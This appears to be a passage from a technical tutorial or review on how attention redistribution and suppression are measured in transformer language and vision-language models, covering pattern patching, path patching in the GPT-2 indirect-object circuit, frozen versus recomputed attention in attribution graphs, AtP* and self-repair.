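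The first of these claims can be tested directly by writing a strong key into an ordinary token to make it a competitor. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, did this in four models that read images and text. In one layer of each model, they gave eight randomly chosen image tokens the key of the model's text sink, the text token that receives the most attention from the question. The eight tokens' share of the attention paid to the image rose from almost zero to between 91 and 97 percent. In three of the models, a random key of the same length gave them at most 9 percent. In the fourth, Pixtral-12B, it gave them 64 percent, because that model's image keys point away from the text sink's key and a random key does not. When the researchers gave the random keys the same component along the text sink's key as a typical image key has, the share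 fell to 1 percent. A key's direction can therefore make a token a strong competitor regardless of what the token contains.

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) separated queries, keys and values by giving each a different predicted answer. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a named shape. The two runs in each pair used different images and different questions. For example, the patched run might ask about a star and the other run about a heart. If the patch carries over the request for a heart, the model should give the letter in the heart of its own image. If the patch carries over the layout, the model should attend to the position the star had in the other image and give the letter at that position in its own image.

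They patched a small set of heads at the word naming the shape and another set of 32 heads at the colon just before the answer.

| Heads | What they take from the other run | Predicted answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the shape word | Queries | Letter in the shape the other run asked for | 81.0% |
| At the shape word | Keys of the image tokens | Letter at the place the requested shape had in the other image | 83.1% |
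| At the shape word | Queries and keys | Letter at the place the other run had selected | 95.0% |
| At the shape word | Values of the image tokens | The model's original answer | 95.4% |
| Before the answer | Queries | Letter at the place the other run had selected | 74.0% |
| Before the answer | Values of the image tokens | The other image's letter, from the originally selected place | 93.7% |

At the shape word, queries and keys together determine which panel the model selects, and the image values pass on only its location. Before the answer, the queries determine where the heads read and the values determine which letter they retrieve. We can see these roles from the model's answers without dividing one number into shares. The same design could test competition between two words if the target, the competitor and a third token each supported a different answer.

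### Pasting part of a row

An experimenter can't restore the target's attention weight without changing the other weights, because softmax weights must sum to one. Pasting T's baseline weight of 0.6 into the competitor run brings the sum to 1.4, so the other weights have to be reduced.

| What happens to the other weights | T | C | B | Contribution with competitor-run values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
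| No edit to the row | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| They stay the same, and the row sums to 1.4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| The whole row shrinks until it sums to one | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| C and B shrink in proportion | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| C gives up the whole difference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| The complete baseline row replaces them | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.70 |

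The recovery ranges from 0.89 to 1.80 logits, even though T's value is the same throughout. Each choice also implies a cause. For example, the softmax would shrink C and B in proportion if T's own score rose, so shrinking them this way reverses a drop in T's score, not a rise in a competitor's. Pasting the complete row avoids an arbitrary choice. When that isn't possible, pasting scores and letting the softmax run is easier to interpret than pasting weights.

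### How much the pattern carries in practice

The fullest comparison of patterns and values comes from *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which studies conflicts between instructions and retrieved text. The researchers gave language models a procedure to follow, such as vegan cooking, and a retrieved document that either supported the procedure or broke it, as a classic tiramisu recipe with eggs and mascarpone would. Across nine models, an average of 25.7 percent of answers followed the procedure when the document conflicted with it, and 78.2 percent did when the document repeated its rules.

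One experiment on four open models copied attention weights, values or both from the supportive run into the conflicting run at one position near the start of the answer, and measured how far the model's preference moved back toward valid answers. Subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect gives the interaction between attention weights and values.

| Model | Both | Values only | Weights only | Interaction |
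|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.367 | 0.934 (68.3%) | 0.207 (15.1%) | 0.226 (16.5%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.175 | 1.472 (67.7%) | 0.265 (12.2%) | 0.438 (20.1%) |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.322 | 0.857 (64.8%) | 0.160 (12.1%) | 0.305 (23.1%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.694 | 1.400 (82.6%) | 0.144 (8.5%) | 0.150 (8.9%) |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that values explain most of the repair, and the results support this conclusion. But switching the attention weights helps more once the supportive values are in place, adding another 17 to 35 percent of the full effect. In every model, this interaction is larger than the effect of the weights alone.

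Redistribution at the answer position is therefore a minor part of this conflict. It could still have played a larger part earlier, because the values at later tokens depend on what those tokens attended to in previous layers, and patching the values also transfers those earlier effects. Jiang and colleagues found that the conflict had spread beyond the retrieved document. They identified directions in the attention output that distinguish conflicting runs from supportive ones, then removed them in new examples. Removing directions found in the document's own tokens improved the models' preference by 0.113 to 0.221, while removing those found in the rest of the prompt improved it by 0.632 to 0.951. Finding which attention patterns produced the values at later tokens requires changing an earlier pattern and letting the later ones recompute.

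Intervening on the value pathway had a modest effect on finished answers. In Llama-3-8B, it raised the share of valid answers by 5.94 percentage points, compared with a 58-point gap between conflicting documents and documents that repeat the rules.

### More attention on the target, same accuracy

Some image tokens, called sinks, draw heavy attention regardless of the question, so they are obvious candidates for suppressing the object the question asks about. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four sinks per image receive 66 percent of the attention from the question to the image. Zhang and colleagues used two methods to stop the sinks from drawing this attention, and tested them on questions about small objects whose locations were known.

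They first moved the attention the sinks received onto the other image tokens, in proportion to the attention those tokens already had. In a separate experiment, they edited the sinks' keys, reducing the component that resembles the text sink's key to the level typical of the image, and let the softmax redistribute the attention.

| | Sinks' attention moved onto the image | Sinks' keys edited |
|---|---|---|
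| Attention to the target, Qwen3-VL-8B | Up to 2.6 times as high | Unchanged |
| Attention to the target, InternVL3.5-8B | Two to three times as high | Unchanged |
| Accuracy, Qwen3-VL-8B | Flat | 73% → 73% |
| Accuracy, InternVL3.5-8B | Flat | 71% → 68% |
| Answers that match the unedited model's | 89–97% | 99% and 94% |

After the key edit, the freed attention went back to the text sink rather than to the target. The text sink's share of the question's attention rose from 57 to 67 percent in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 44 to 65 percent in InternVL3.5-8B. The forced redistribution then did give the target more attention, but accuracy still didn't improve. Both results contradict the claim that these sinks suppress the target in these models.

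This result is limited because the target covers about 0.3 percent of a typical image, so attention to it may have remained small even after more than doubling. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure, since it stayed flat while 3 to 11 percent of the answers changed. A logit difference would have shown whether the target's answer rose relative to the others without becoming the top answer.

The key edit also produced a misleading sign of success. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most attended image token was never on the target before the edit, but was on it in 47 percent of images afterwards. The target had gained no attention and ranked first only because the tokens above it had lost theirs. A heatmap scaled to its brightest point would therefore wrongly suggest that attention had moved to the target.

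### Patterns that do not suit the current run

An attention pattern patched in from another run may direct a head to the right token while the rest of the model is still processing a different task. Variengien and Winsor (2023) encountered this in Pythia-2.8b, as described in *Look Before You Leap*. Given a short story followed by a question about the season, the model assigned the right season an average probability of 0.51. Variengien and Winsor wanted it to name the main character instead.

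One patch replaced the whole residual stream at the last token, partway through the model, with the one from a run that asked for the name. The name then had a probability of 0.69. A second patch replaced only the attention patterns, using those from a run in which the question about the name followed the same story. It replaced every head's attention to the story and rescaled the weights to sum to one. The probability of the season, the original answer, fell to 0.06, but the name reached only 0.14.

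With the patched patterns, the heads' direct contribution to the name was about 9 percent above its level in the run that asked for the name, but the contribution of the multilayer perceptrons was 26 percent below its level in that run. Variengien and Winsor speculate that late perceptrons detect a mismatch between the question and the token being read and work against it, though they did not test this. The perceptrons may instead be unable to promote a name without the content of the right question. Under either explanation, a weak result from pattern patching does not show that attention was unimportant. This problem should be smaller for prompts that differ in a single word than for prompts with different questions.

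### Patching many heads at once

Patching every head also makes a result harder to interpret. Some heads lower the logit of the token they attend to, so restoring attention to the target in every head also restores this suppression. A patched head also changes the residual stream that later layers receive, so if the experimenter patches rows at several positions, the values at those positions change in later layers. Patching only the last position's row avoids most of this, because earlier positions cannot attend to the last one and their values do not change.

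A better approach is to test heads one at a time and then patch a small group. Gandikota and colleagues used 200 pairs of runs to screen all 1,152 heads of their model, another 100 to choose the size of the group, and a separate 500 to measure the results. Patching the queries of the 32 selected heads changed the answer in a way that patching the queries of 32 random heads from the same layers never did.

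Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) needed to patch the attention of only four heads in an experiment on GPT-2 Medium, reported in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. Their prompts described three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. The model always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6 percent of the time. In the indirect-object task, the same model uses three inhibition heads to steer later heads away from the repeated name, and a negative head to lower that name's logit. On the colour task, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all three colours, and the negative head attended mostly to the first token.

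Merullo and colleagues set the attention patterns of these four heads by hand, putting half the attention on each wrong colour. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, and no previously correct answer became wrong. Editing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5 percent, and editing only the negative head gave 78.1 percent. These results show that the model's later layers can use the signal when these heads supply it. They do not measure what the model could do unaided, because the researchers had to know the answer to choose the pattern.

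The later heads that copy a colour into the answer also attended, on average, 8.7 percent less to the wrong colours and 2.7 percent more to the right one. The right colour may have gained attention because the wrong ones lost it or because its own attention score rose. Comparing its attention weight with that of an unrelated token in each head would distinguish these explanations.

### Prompts that do not line up

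Pattern patching matches tokens by position, so one extra token before the target misaligns the attention weights. If the baseline row in the example is applied one position late, C receives the 0.6 meant for T, and B receives the 0.1 meant for C. With the competitor run's values, and neighbouring tokens that have no effect on the answer, the head contributes −0.6 instead of 1.7. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that restoring the baseline pattern worsens the result.

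Two prompts can easily differ in token count, because a word in capital letters often splits into more tokens than the same word in lower case. Merullo and colleagues adapted their colour task so that every prompt had the same number of tokens. Jiang and colleagues matched the facts across their documents but had a language model word each one separately, and texts written that way seldom line up token by token. When the tokens don't line up, combining one run's attention weights with the other's values by position applies the weights to the wrong words, which can distort either share.

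Shifting an attention row by one place to realign it corrects the positions but leaves other changes in the values. Huang and colleagues compared the effect of rotating stored keys to new positions with that of actually reordering the prompt. In the first layer, the change of position explained nearly all of the response. At layers 14 and 21, most of the response came from changes in the content of the tokens' representations, because the tokens had attended to a different context in earlier layers. Replacing C with a neutral word of equal token length avoids the shift.

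## Letting attention patterns recompute after an earlier change

Pattern patching replaces a head's attention weights directly. But the suspected cause of suppression is often an earlier component, such as a head that makes a later head attend to the competitor. An experimenter can test this by editing the earlier component and observing the later heads. The edit changes the values that later heads read, and usually their queries and keys. The experimenter can freeze the later attention patterns at their original weights or let the model recompute them from the changed queries and keys.

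### Two runs and the gap between them

Running the edit both ways shows how much of its effect passes through attention:

1. Run the model on the text unchanged, and save the attention pattern of every head after the point of the edit.
2. Make the edit and let the model recompute everything that follows. The change in the logit difference is the total effect.
3. Make the same edit, but overwrite each later pattern with the saved one. The change is now the frozen-pattern effect.
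4. Subtract the frozen-pattern effect from the total effect.

```
clean = record(model, text)               # saves every attention pattern

def freeze(pattern, layer, head):         # runs just after each softmax
    if (layer, head) in FROZEN:
        return clean.pattern[layer, head]
    return pattern

full   = run(model, text, edit=EDIT)
frozen = run(model, text, edit=EDIT, after_softmax=freeze)

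total_effect      = full.logit_diff   - clean.logit_diff
frozen_effect     = frozen.logit_diff - clean.logit_diff
through_attention = total_effect - frozen_effect
```

Two checks catch most coding errors. Without an edit, a run with frozen attention patterns must reproduce the original logits. If the edit changes only one head's query, freezing that head's pattern must remove the entire effect, because a query affects the output only through the attention pattern.

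Suppose an earlier head strengthens the competitor C's key and supplies part of the target T's useful content. The experimenter removes that head. In a later head, C's unnormalized weight falls from 7 to 1, and T's effect on the answer falls from 4 to 3. The third token, B, has no effect on the answer.

| Run | Weight on T | Weight on C | Weight on B | T's effect | Contribution to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
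| No edit | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Earlier head removed, pattern frozen | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Earlier head removed, pattern recomputed | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3 | 1.50 |

Removing the earlier head lowers the answer's logit by 0.2 when the attention pattern is frozen, but raises it by 0.7 when the pattern is recomputed. The effect through attention is therefore +0.9. An analysis based only on frozen patterns would make the head seem helpful, giving the wrong sign for its total effect.

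That figure depends on the edited values. The new pattern would have added 1.2 if T's effect had stayed at 4, so the gap includes an interaction between pattern and values. It also includes all later effects of the changed patterns, such as new values in the layers above. The gap does not distinguish a weaker competitor from a stronger target, but the ratio test does when applied to each head that contributes much to the gap.

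To find which heads are responsible for the effect, the experimenter can recompute the attention patterns in a chosen group of heads and freeze the rest, which measures the group's effect when no other head's pattern changes. Alternatively, the experimenter can freeze only the chosen group and measure how much of the total effect disappears. The two results will differ if one head's new pattern changes what another head does.

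One can also restore a single input to a later layer after the edit. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, using sequences of the form A B … C D … A, where the model should continue with B. Attention from the later A can locate B only if B's position carries information about the token before it. Cheng and colleagues disrupted the layers that add this information, then restored the original query, key or value in the attention layer that uses it.

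In Qwen3.5-4B, the disruption lowered the logit of B relative to D by 1.44, and restoring the key at B's position recovered 1.42 of that. Restoring the value, the query or a key at another position recovered much less. A key affects the output only through the attention pattern, so nearly all of the loss came from a change in that pattern. In a 318-million-parameter model with both recurrent and attention layers, restoring the keys in two attention layers recovered 1.84 of the 2.22 lost. The disruption weakened the target's own key, so these are cases of a demoted target, even though a distractor was available to take the attention.

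### The indirect-object circuit

The standard example of an effect that passes through attention is the indirect-object task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 examples from 15 sentence templates, the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

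"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backward from the logits and found 26 attention heads in seven classes. One class is the S-Inhibition heads, where "S" stands for the subject of the second clause, such as John in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Main influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Token after the first "John" | First "John" | Keys of the Induction heads |
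| Duplicate Token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Values of the S-Inhibition heads |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Token after the first "John" | Values of the S-Inhibition heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Last token | Second "John" | Queries of the Name Movers |
| Name Mover | 3 | Last token | "Mary" | Raise the logit of the name they read |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Last token | "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name they read |
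| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Last token | Varies | Support the answer if the Name Movers are gone |

On average, the Name Movers put 59 percent of their attention on "Mary". To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed each name's early representation through a head's value and output matrices and converted the result to vocabulary scores. For each Name Mover, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. These heads would therefore promote "John" just as readily if they attended to it, so the model's choice depends on where they attend.

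### Path patching into a query

An earlier head can influence a Name Mover through its query, its keys or its values. Wang and colleagues set the values aside because Name Movers copy what they read. They expected the key at "Mary" to carry little information about the task, since that name comes early in the sentence. They therefore focused on the query at the last token and developed path patching to find which earlier heads affect it.

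For each original sentence, they wrote a second one with the same structure but three unrelated names, which removes the information needed to choose between Mary and John. To test one earlier head, the sender, they then did the following:

1. They ran both sentences and saved the output of every head.
2. They ran the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the second sentence. They held every other head's output at its original value but let the multilayer perceptrons and normalization recompute. From this run they saved the queries that the Name Movers would have received.
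3. They ran the original sentence once more and inserted only those queries. The Name Movers computed new attention patterns from them, and the rest of the model recomputed as usual.

Path patching freezes the other heads in its second step so that the sender can't act through an intermediate head, and recomputes attention patterns in its third step so that the changed query can move attention. Wang and colleagues averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

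Patching any one of four heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) into the Name Movers' queries lowered the logit difference considerably. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". In the unedited model, these S-Inhibition heads therefore reduce the Name Movers' attention to the repeated name.

### What the heads write

The S-Inhibition heads give the second "John" an average of 51 percent of their attention. Wang and colleagues proposed that these heads pass on two signals, one identifying the repeated name and one giving the position of its first occurrence. To separate the signals, they replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences and let the rest of the model recompute. Some of these sentences had random names in the same positions, while others swapped the positions of Mary and the first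 John or made Mary the repeated name.

| Name signal | Logit difference, original position signal | Logit difference, inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone made John's logit higher than Mary's, while inverting the name signal alone only halved the logit difference in Mary's favour. Inverting both reversed the difference almost completely, and the Name Movers copied "John". The logit difference is approximately 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal is +1 if original, −1 if inverted and 0 for a random name. Across all six results, this formula has an average error of 7 percent of the original logit difference.

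The position signal seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of John. Taking the heads' outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the occurrences left the logit difference at 3.57. The signal comes from the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. When Wang and colleagues patched those heads' outputs from sentences with altered positions, the logit difference fell at least 88 percent as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition heads. When they changed the repeated name but not its position, it fell less than 8 percent as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition heads.

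### A demoted name, not a winning competitor

In this circuit, the S-Inhibition heads lower the attention score of "John", rather than "Mary" drawing attention away from it. Suppose that, without their signal, a Name Mover gives unnormalized weights of 6 to "Mary", 6 to the first "John" and 3 to the other tokens together. The signal changes the query so that the weight on "John" falls to 1.

| | "Mary" | First "John" | Other tokens | Ratio of "John" to others | Ratio of "Mary" to others |
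|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the signal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| With the signal | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1/3 | 2 |

The "John" token loses attention because the new query matches its key poorly. The score for "Mary" has not changed, so it cannot have caused that loss. "Mary" gains attention only because the softmax redistributes what "John" lost.

Redistribution explains why Mary loses attention when the experimenter removes the signal. John's score rises, so John receives attention that would otherwise go to Mary. The same path-patching result therefore supports the claim that John draws attention away from Mary in the patched run, but not the claim that another token draws attention away from John in the normal run.

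Attention could move from John to Mary because the query avoids John or because it favours Mary. The signal's origin suggests that it demotes John, since the S-Inhibition heads read mostly from the second "John" and the heads that supply them detect earlier occurrences of the same name. If the model demotes repeated names, repeating Mary should demote her too. Consistent with this, when Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the logit difference between Mary and John fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave John the higher logit 23.4 percent of the time. That figure was only 0.4 percent when the inserted sentence named John instead, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. Wang and colleagues caution that they did not analyse the circuit on these longer texts, where the S-Inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary".

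If the attention patterns had been frozen, the central result would have disappeared, because a changed query can't affect a Name Mover whose attention weights are fixed. The path from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers' queries would have had an effect of exactly zero. The nine heads in the first three rows of the circuit table would have shown no effect along this route either. They mostly pass information to the S-Inhibition heads through values, which a frozen pattern preserves, but the S-Inhibition heads then act on the Name Movers' queries. The analysis would have shown that the Name Movers copied "Mary" but not why they didn't copy "John".

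### Why attribution graphs freeze the patterns

Freezing attention patterns lets researchers divide credit among thousands of parts of a model in a single calculation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used this technique to build attribution graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller research model. They first trained a substitute for each model's multilayer perceptrons, made of features that are mostly inactive and often respond to a recognizable concept. For a given text, they then fixed the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their original values.

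After these steps, the influence of one feature on a later one is linear. The input to each feature is the sum of its incoming edges, and each edge is the source feature's activity multiplied by a fixed weight. That weight is the sum of the contributions from all direct routes between the two features. The contribution of a route through an attention head includes the recorded attention weight and the head's value and output matrices. If the attention weights could change, two features might affect a third jointly, and there would be no single correct way to divide that effect between them.

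The drawback is that an edge shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In one example, the smaller model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have a clear path to the answer, while "National" has almost no path. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly helps direct attention, which the graph can't represent.

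The problem is worse when the model uses attention to choose its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B when asked which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces this answer to features on the tokens of option B, but doesn't show how the model selected that option over the other two. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for many such cases.

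Their validation experiments did not expose this gap because they also froze the attention patterns, so attention could not change when they suppressed a feature in the real model to check an edge. They acknowledge that the direct effects in a graph are then "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that the informative part of the test is whether the later, indirect effects follow. They also compared how the linear version and the real model responded to the same disturbances. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but this figure excludes errors caused by changes in attention because the patterns were frozen in both. Repeating each suppression with recomputed patterns would show which edges still hold when attention can change.

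Later work also holds attention patterns fixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the open-source program circuit-tracer, which freezes the patterns, and notes that the resulting direct effects, though exact, leave out any influence on attention. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends attribution graphs to the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. It also treats the attention weights as constants and describes explaining them as a separate, harder problem.

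### Dividing an attention score among pairs of features

The pairwise breakdown of attention scores by Kamath and colleagues, which they call query-key attribution, addresses part of this problem. Queries and keys are linear functions of the residual stream, so if the residual stream at the query is a sum of features u_i with strengths f_i, and the one at the key is a sum of features w_j with strengths g_j, then

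s = (1/√d) Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (W_Q u_i) · (W_K w_j) + bias and error terms,

where d is the key's length. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and the terms add up to the score exactly. Models that rotate queries and keys by position need an adjustment, because position then affects the score without appearing in the residual stream.

To link these scores to an attribution graph, Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. This is difficult if two features are several layers apart, because the number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the distance. They avoid this problem by describing the residual stream with features at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer of heads.

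For a claim about competition between T and C, the experimenter can subtract the pair contributions to C's score from those to T's, because the ratio of the two attention weights depends only on the difference between the scores. If a query feature adds 2 to T's score and subtracts 1 from C's, it raises the ratio of T's weight to C's by a factor of e³, or about 20. This comparison explains why the head attends more to one token than to the other, but not how much a third token reduces attention to both.

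Kamath and colleagues returned to the sentence that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Aunt Sally". Pairs of features that both represented the name of an aunt or uncle were among the strongest contributors to the relevant heads' attention scores. The researchers removed this name feature from "Sally" only in the score computation of the heads that carried the most information from "Sally" to the last token. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. Because the edit left the value vector of "Sally" unchanged, its effect came through the attention scores.

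In the multiple-choice question, the important heads gave high scores to keys that carried a feature for correct answers. They did this to some extent for any query, and more strongly when the text called for a choice among options. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the feature in the keys of option B, sometimes while also adding it to the keys of option A or C. They took the resulting changes in the model's answer as confirmation of the mechanism.

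These edits show that the keys control the choice, but all three weaken B's own keys, so they don't isolate redistribution. To isolate it, the experimenter would add the feature to A's keys and leave B's unchanged. B's scores in those heads would then stay the same, and any attention B lost there would have gone to A.

Another case concerns yes-or-no questions about whether a banana is yellow, or whether it is red. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they conflict. Kamath and colleagues call these concordance heads and discordance heads. Pairing "banana" with "yellow" raises the attention score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads, while pairing it with "red" has the opposite effects.

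Starting from the question about yellow, the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of both groups of heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" took a larger edit to the concordance heads. Freezing the attention patterns would have hidden these effects, but they don't involve one token drawing attention away from another. The answer depends on which group of heads attends to "banana", so an effect can pass entirely through attention without one token suppressing another by redistributing it.

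Kamath and colleagues still have to find inhibitory effects by hand, and the size of a contribution to an attention score is a poor guide on its own. A large negative contribution may be irrelevant, because many tokens would receive almost no attention even without it. Suppose a token holds 0.1 percent of the attention. Removing a contribution of −2 from its score would raise its share to only 0.7 percent, but removing one of −7 would raise it to 52 percent. Ranking tokens by the attention weight they would gain if the contribution were removed is therefore more useful than ranking contributions by size. The experimenter must still decide which of many contributions to remove, and several small ones may matter only together.

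### Recomputing one softmax exactly

Rerunning the whole model for every query and key takes a lot of compute. In AtP*, Kramár and colleagues correct attribution patching by recomputing only the changed head's softmax and using a gradient to estimate the rest. This is a middle option between freezing the attention pattern and recomputing everything.

For a query, they combine the query from the altered run with the keys from the original run and apply the softmax to get new weights a′. If g_k is the rate at which the chosen measure of the output changes with the weight on token k, the estimated effect is

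Σ_k (a′_k − a_k) g_k.

A changed key is harder to handle, because every later position can attend to it and its effect is a sum over all those queries. Recomputing a whole row for each combination of query and key would take a number of operations that grows with the cube of the text's length. But changing one token's score rescales all the other weights by the same factor, so the sum for one query reduces to

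(a′_j − a_j)(g_j − ḡ),

where ḡ is the weighted mean of g over the other tokens. The cost then grows only with the square of the length, as it does for ordinary attention.

In the earlier example, if only C's key changes, C's weight might fall from 0.70 to 0.25. T has a g of 4 and the other tokens have a g of 0, so ḡ is 2.67. The estimate is −0.45 × (0 − 2.67) = 1.20 logits, which exactly matches the increase in the head's contribution when T's weight rises from 0.20 to 0.50.

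The gradient still gives only a linear approximation of every later softmax, so the estimate can miss an effect that passes through a later head with saturated attention. An experimenter looking for suppression can use AtP* to choose candidates and then measure the best ones with full runs, as Kramár and colleagues do.

They also found that the gradient can fail when a component's direct effect and its effects through later layers nearly cancel, because a small error in either part can then make a large effect look negligible. To address this, they repeat the gradient calculation once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking the gradient is equivalent to freezing the layer's output at its original value. In Pythia-12B, this raised the ranking of several important neurons that the plain gradient had ranked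 too low. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, so later layers had been cancelling most of their direct effect.

### When later heads compensate

Such cancellation is one reason not to rely only on recomputed patterns. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers and let the rest of the model recompute, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. The eight Backup Name Movers made up for much of the loss, and the Negative Name Movers reduced the logit difference less than before. One of them, L10H7, began to increase it. The total effect alone would have made the heads that normally copy the answer seem almost unnecessary.

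McDougall and colleagues later found that the Negative Name Movers attend more to a name that earlier heads have promoted, which fits how these heads respond here. They should therefore attend less to "Mary" once the Name Movers are removed, and freezing the attention patterns would prevent that part of the repair.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair occurs because later components were already opposing the removed component in the unedited model, and removing it also removes their opposition. On this view, the later components are not detecting a loss and making up for it. This matters for experiments on suppression, because a rise in the answer after an edit might come from a target regaining attention or from a later head that no longer suppresses the answer.

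Both kinds of response can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. With more heads removed, the backup response grew and copy suppression weakened, until almost none of the suppression remained after the tenth. A second comparison removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. The backup heads' contribution, which had risen after the full removal, then barely changed or fell slightly. Cutting the direct path therefore does not reproduce the backup response, which must depend on something else that the full removal changes. A path-patching experiment that tests only direct links could miss that dependence.

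The amount of compensation varies widely between models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studies induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. Replacing the outputs of the five strongest induction heads with their averages removed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the benefit that models gained from repeated text. The loss was smallest in two of the larger GPT-2 models, GPT-2 Large (3.6 percent) and GPT-2 Medium (4.7 percent).

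Compensation can also occur in the attention patterns. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to edit roughly 3 to 10 percent of its heads. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many edits. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head starts attending to it instead, but they left a closer study to future work.

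To test a claim about redistribution in a particular head, it often makes sense to recompute that head's pattern and freeze the others. Suppose an edit returns attention to the target in one head and raises the answer's logit by 1.0, and a later head then shifts its own attention and lowers the logit by 0.7. Recomputing only the first head's pattern gives an effect of 1.0, which measures the redistribution. Recomputing every pattern gives 0.3, which measures how much the redistribution matters to the model's behaviour. Reporting only the 0.3 may lead readers to dismiss a real mechanism, and reporting only the 1.0 may exaggerate its importance.

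### When leaving out the softmax works better

The other argument against always tracing effects through attention is that a poor estimate of the softmax's response can be worse than no estimate. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides credit for a model's output backward, layer by layer. At each attention layer, AttnLRP sends half of the credit to the values and half to the attention weights, then passes the second half back through the softmax. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and sends all the credit to the values.

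As a reference, You and colleagues removed one token at a time with the attention mask and measured the change in the model's output. This leave-one-out test is an attention knockout of the token in every layer, so it includes the effect of the removed token's attention going to other tokens. They used BERT models trained to classify film reviews from SST, which has short texts, and IMDB, which has longer ones.

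| Method | Treats attention weights as | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | Variable | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | Constant | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Leaving out the softmax more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. You et al. suggest that words in longer texts are more closely related, which makes it harder to credit each word separately. When they switched methods in only some layers, the middle and later layers produced most of the improvement.

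They attribute the problem to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which uses a linear approximation around the original scores. When several large scores are nearly equal, this approximation can be a poor guide to what will happen if one token is removed. But CP-LRP also stops giving half of the credit to the attention weights, so the improvement can't be attributed to the change in the softmax rule alone.

The result also doesn't show that attention patterns stayed the same when tokens were removed. CP-LRP scores leave out the effect of a token drawing attention away from others, while leave-one-out scores include it. Even on SST, the two correlate at 0.52, so CP-LRP accounts for only about 27 percent of the variation in the leave-one-out scores.

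## How published claims of distraction fare under these tests

Researchers have described irrelevant images, forbidden words, unusual capitalization and false statements as competing with other parts of a prompt. Each study ran only some of the tests, so which explanations remain open depends on which tests it skipped.

### Irrelevant images

Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, asked models about one image in prompts that also contained up to five irrelevant images (distractors). They used 9,052 multiple-choice questions on counting, spatial relations and perception, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose it under every rotation of the options. With five distractors, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 28 layers, fell from 70.7 to 51.4 percent.

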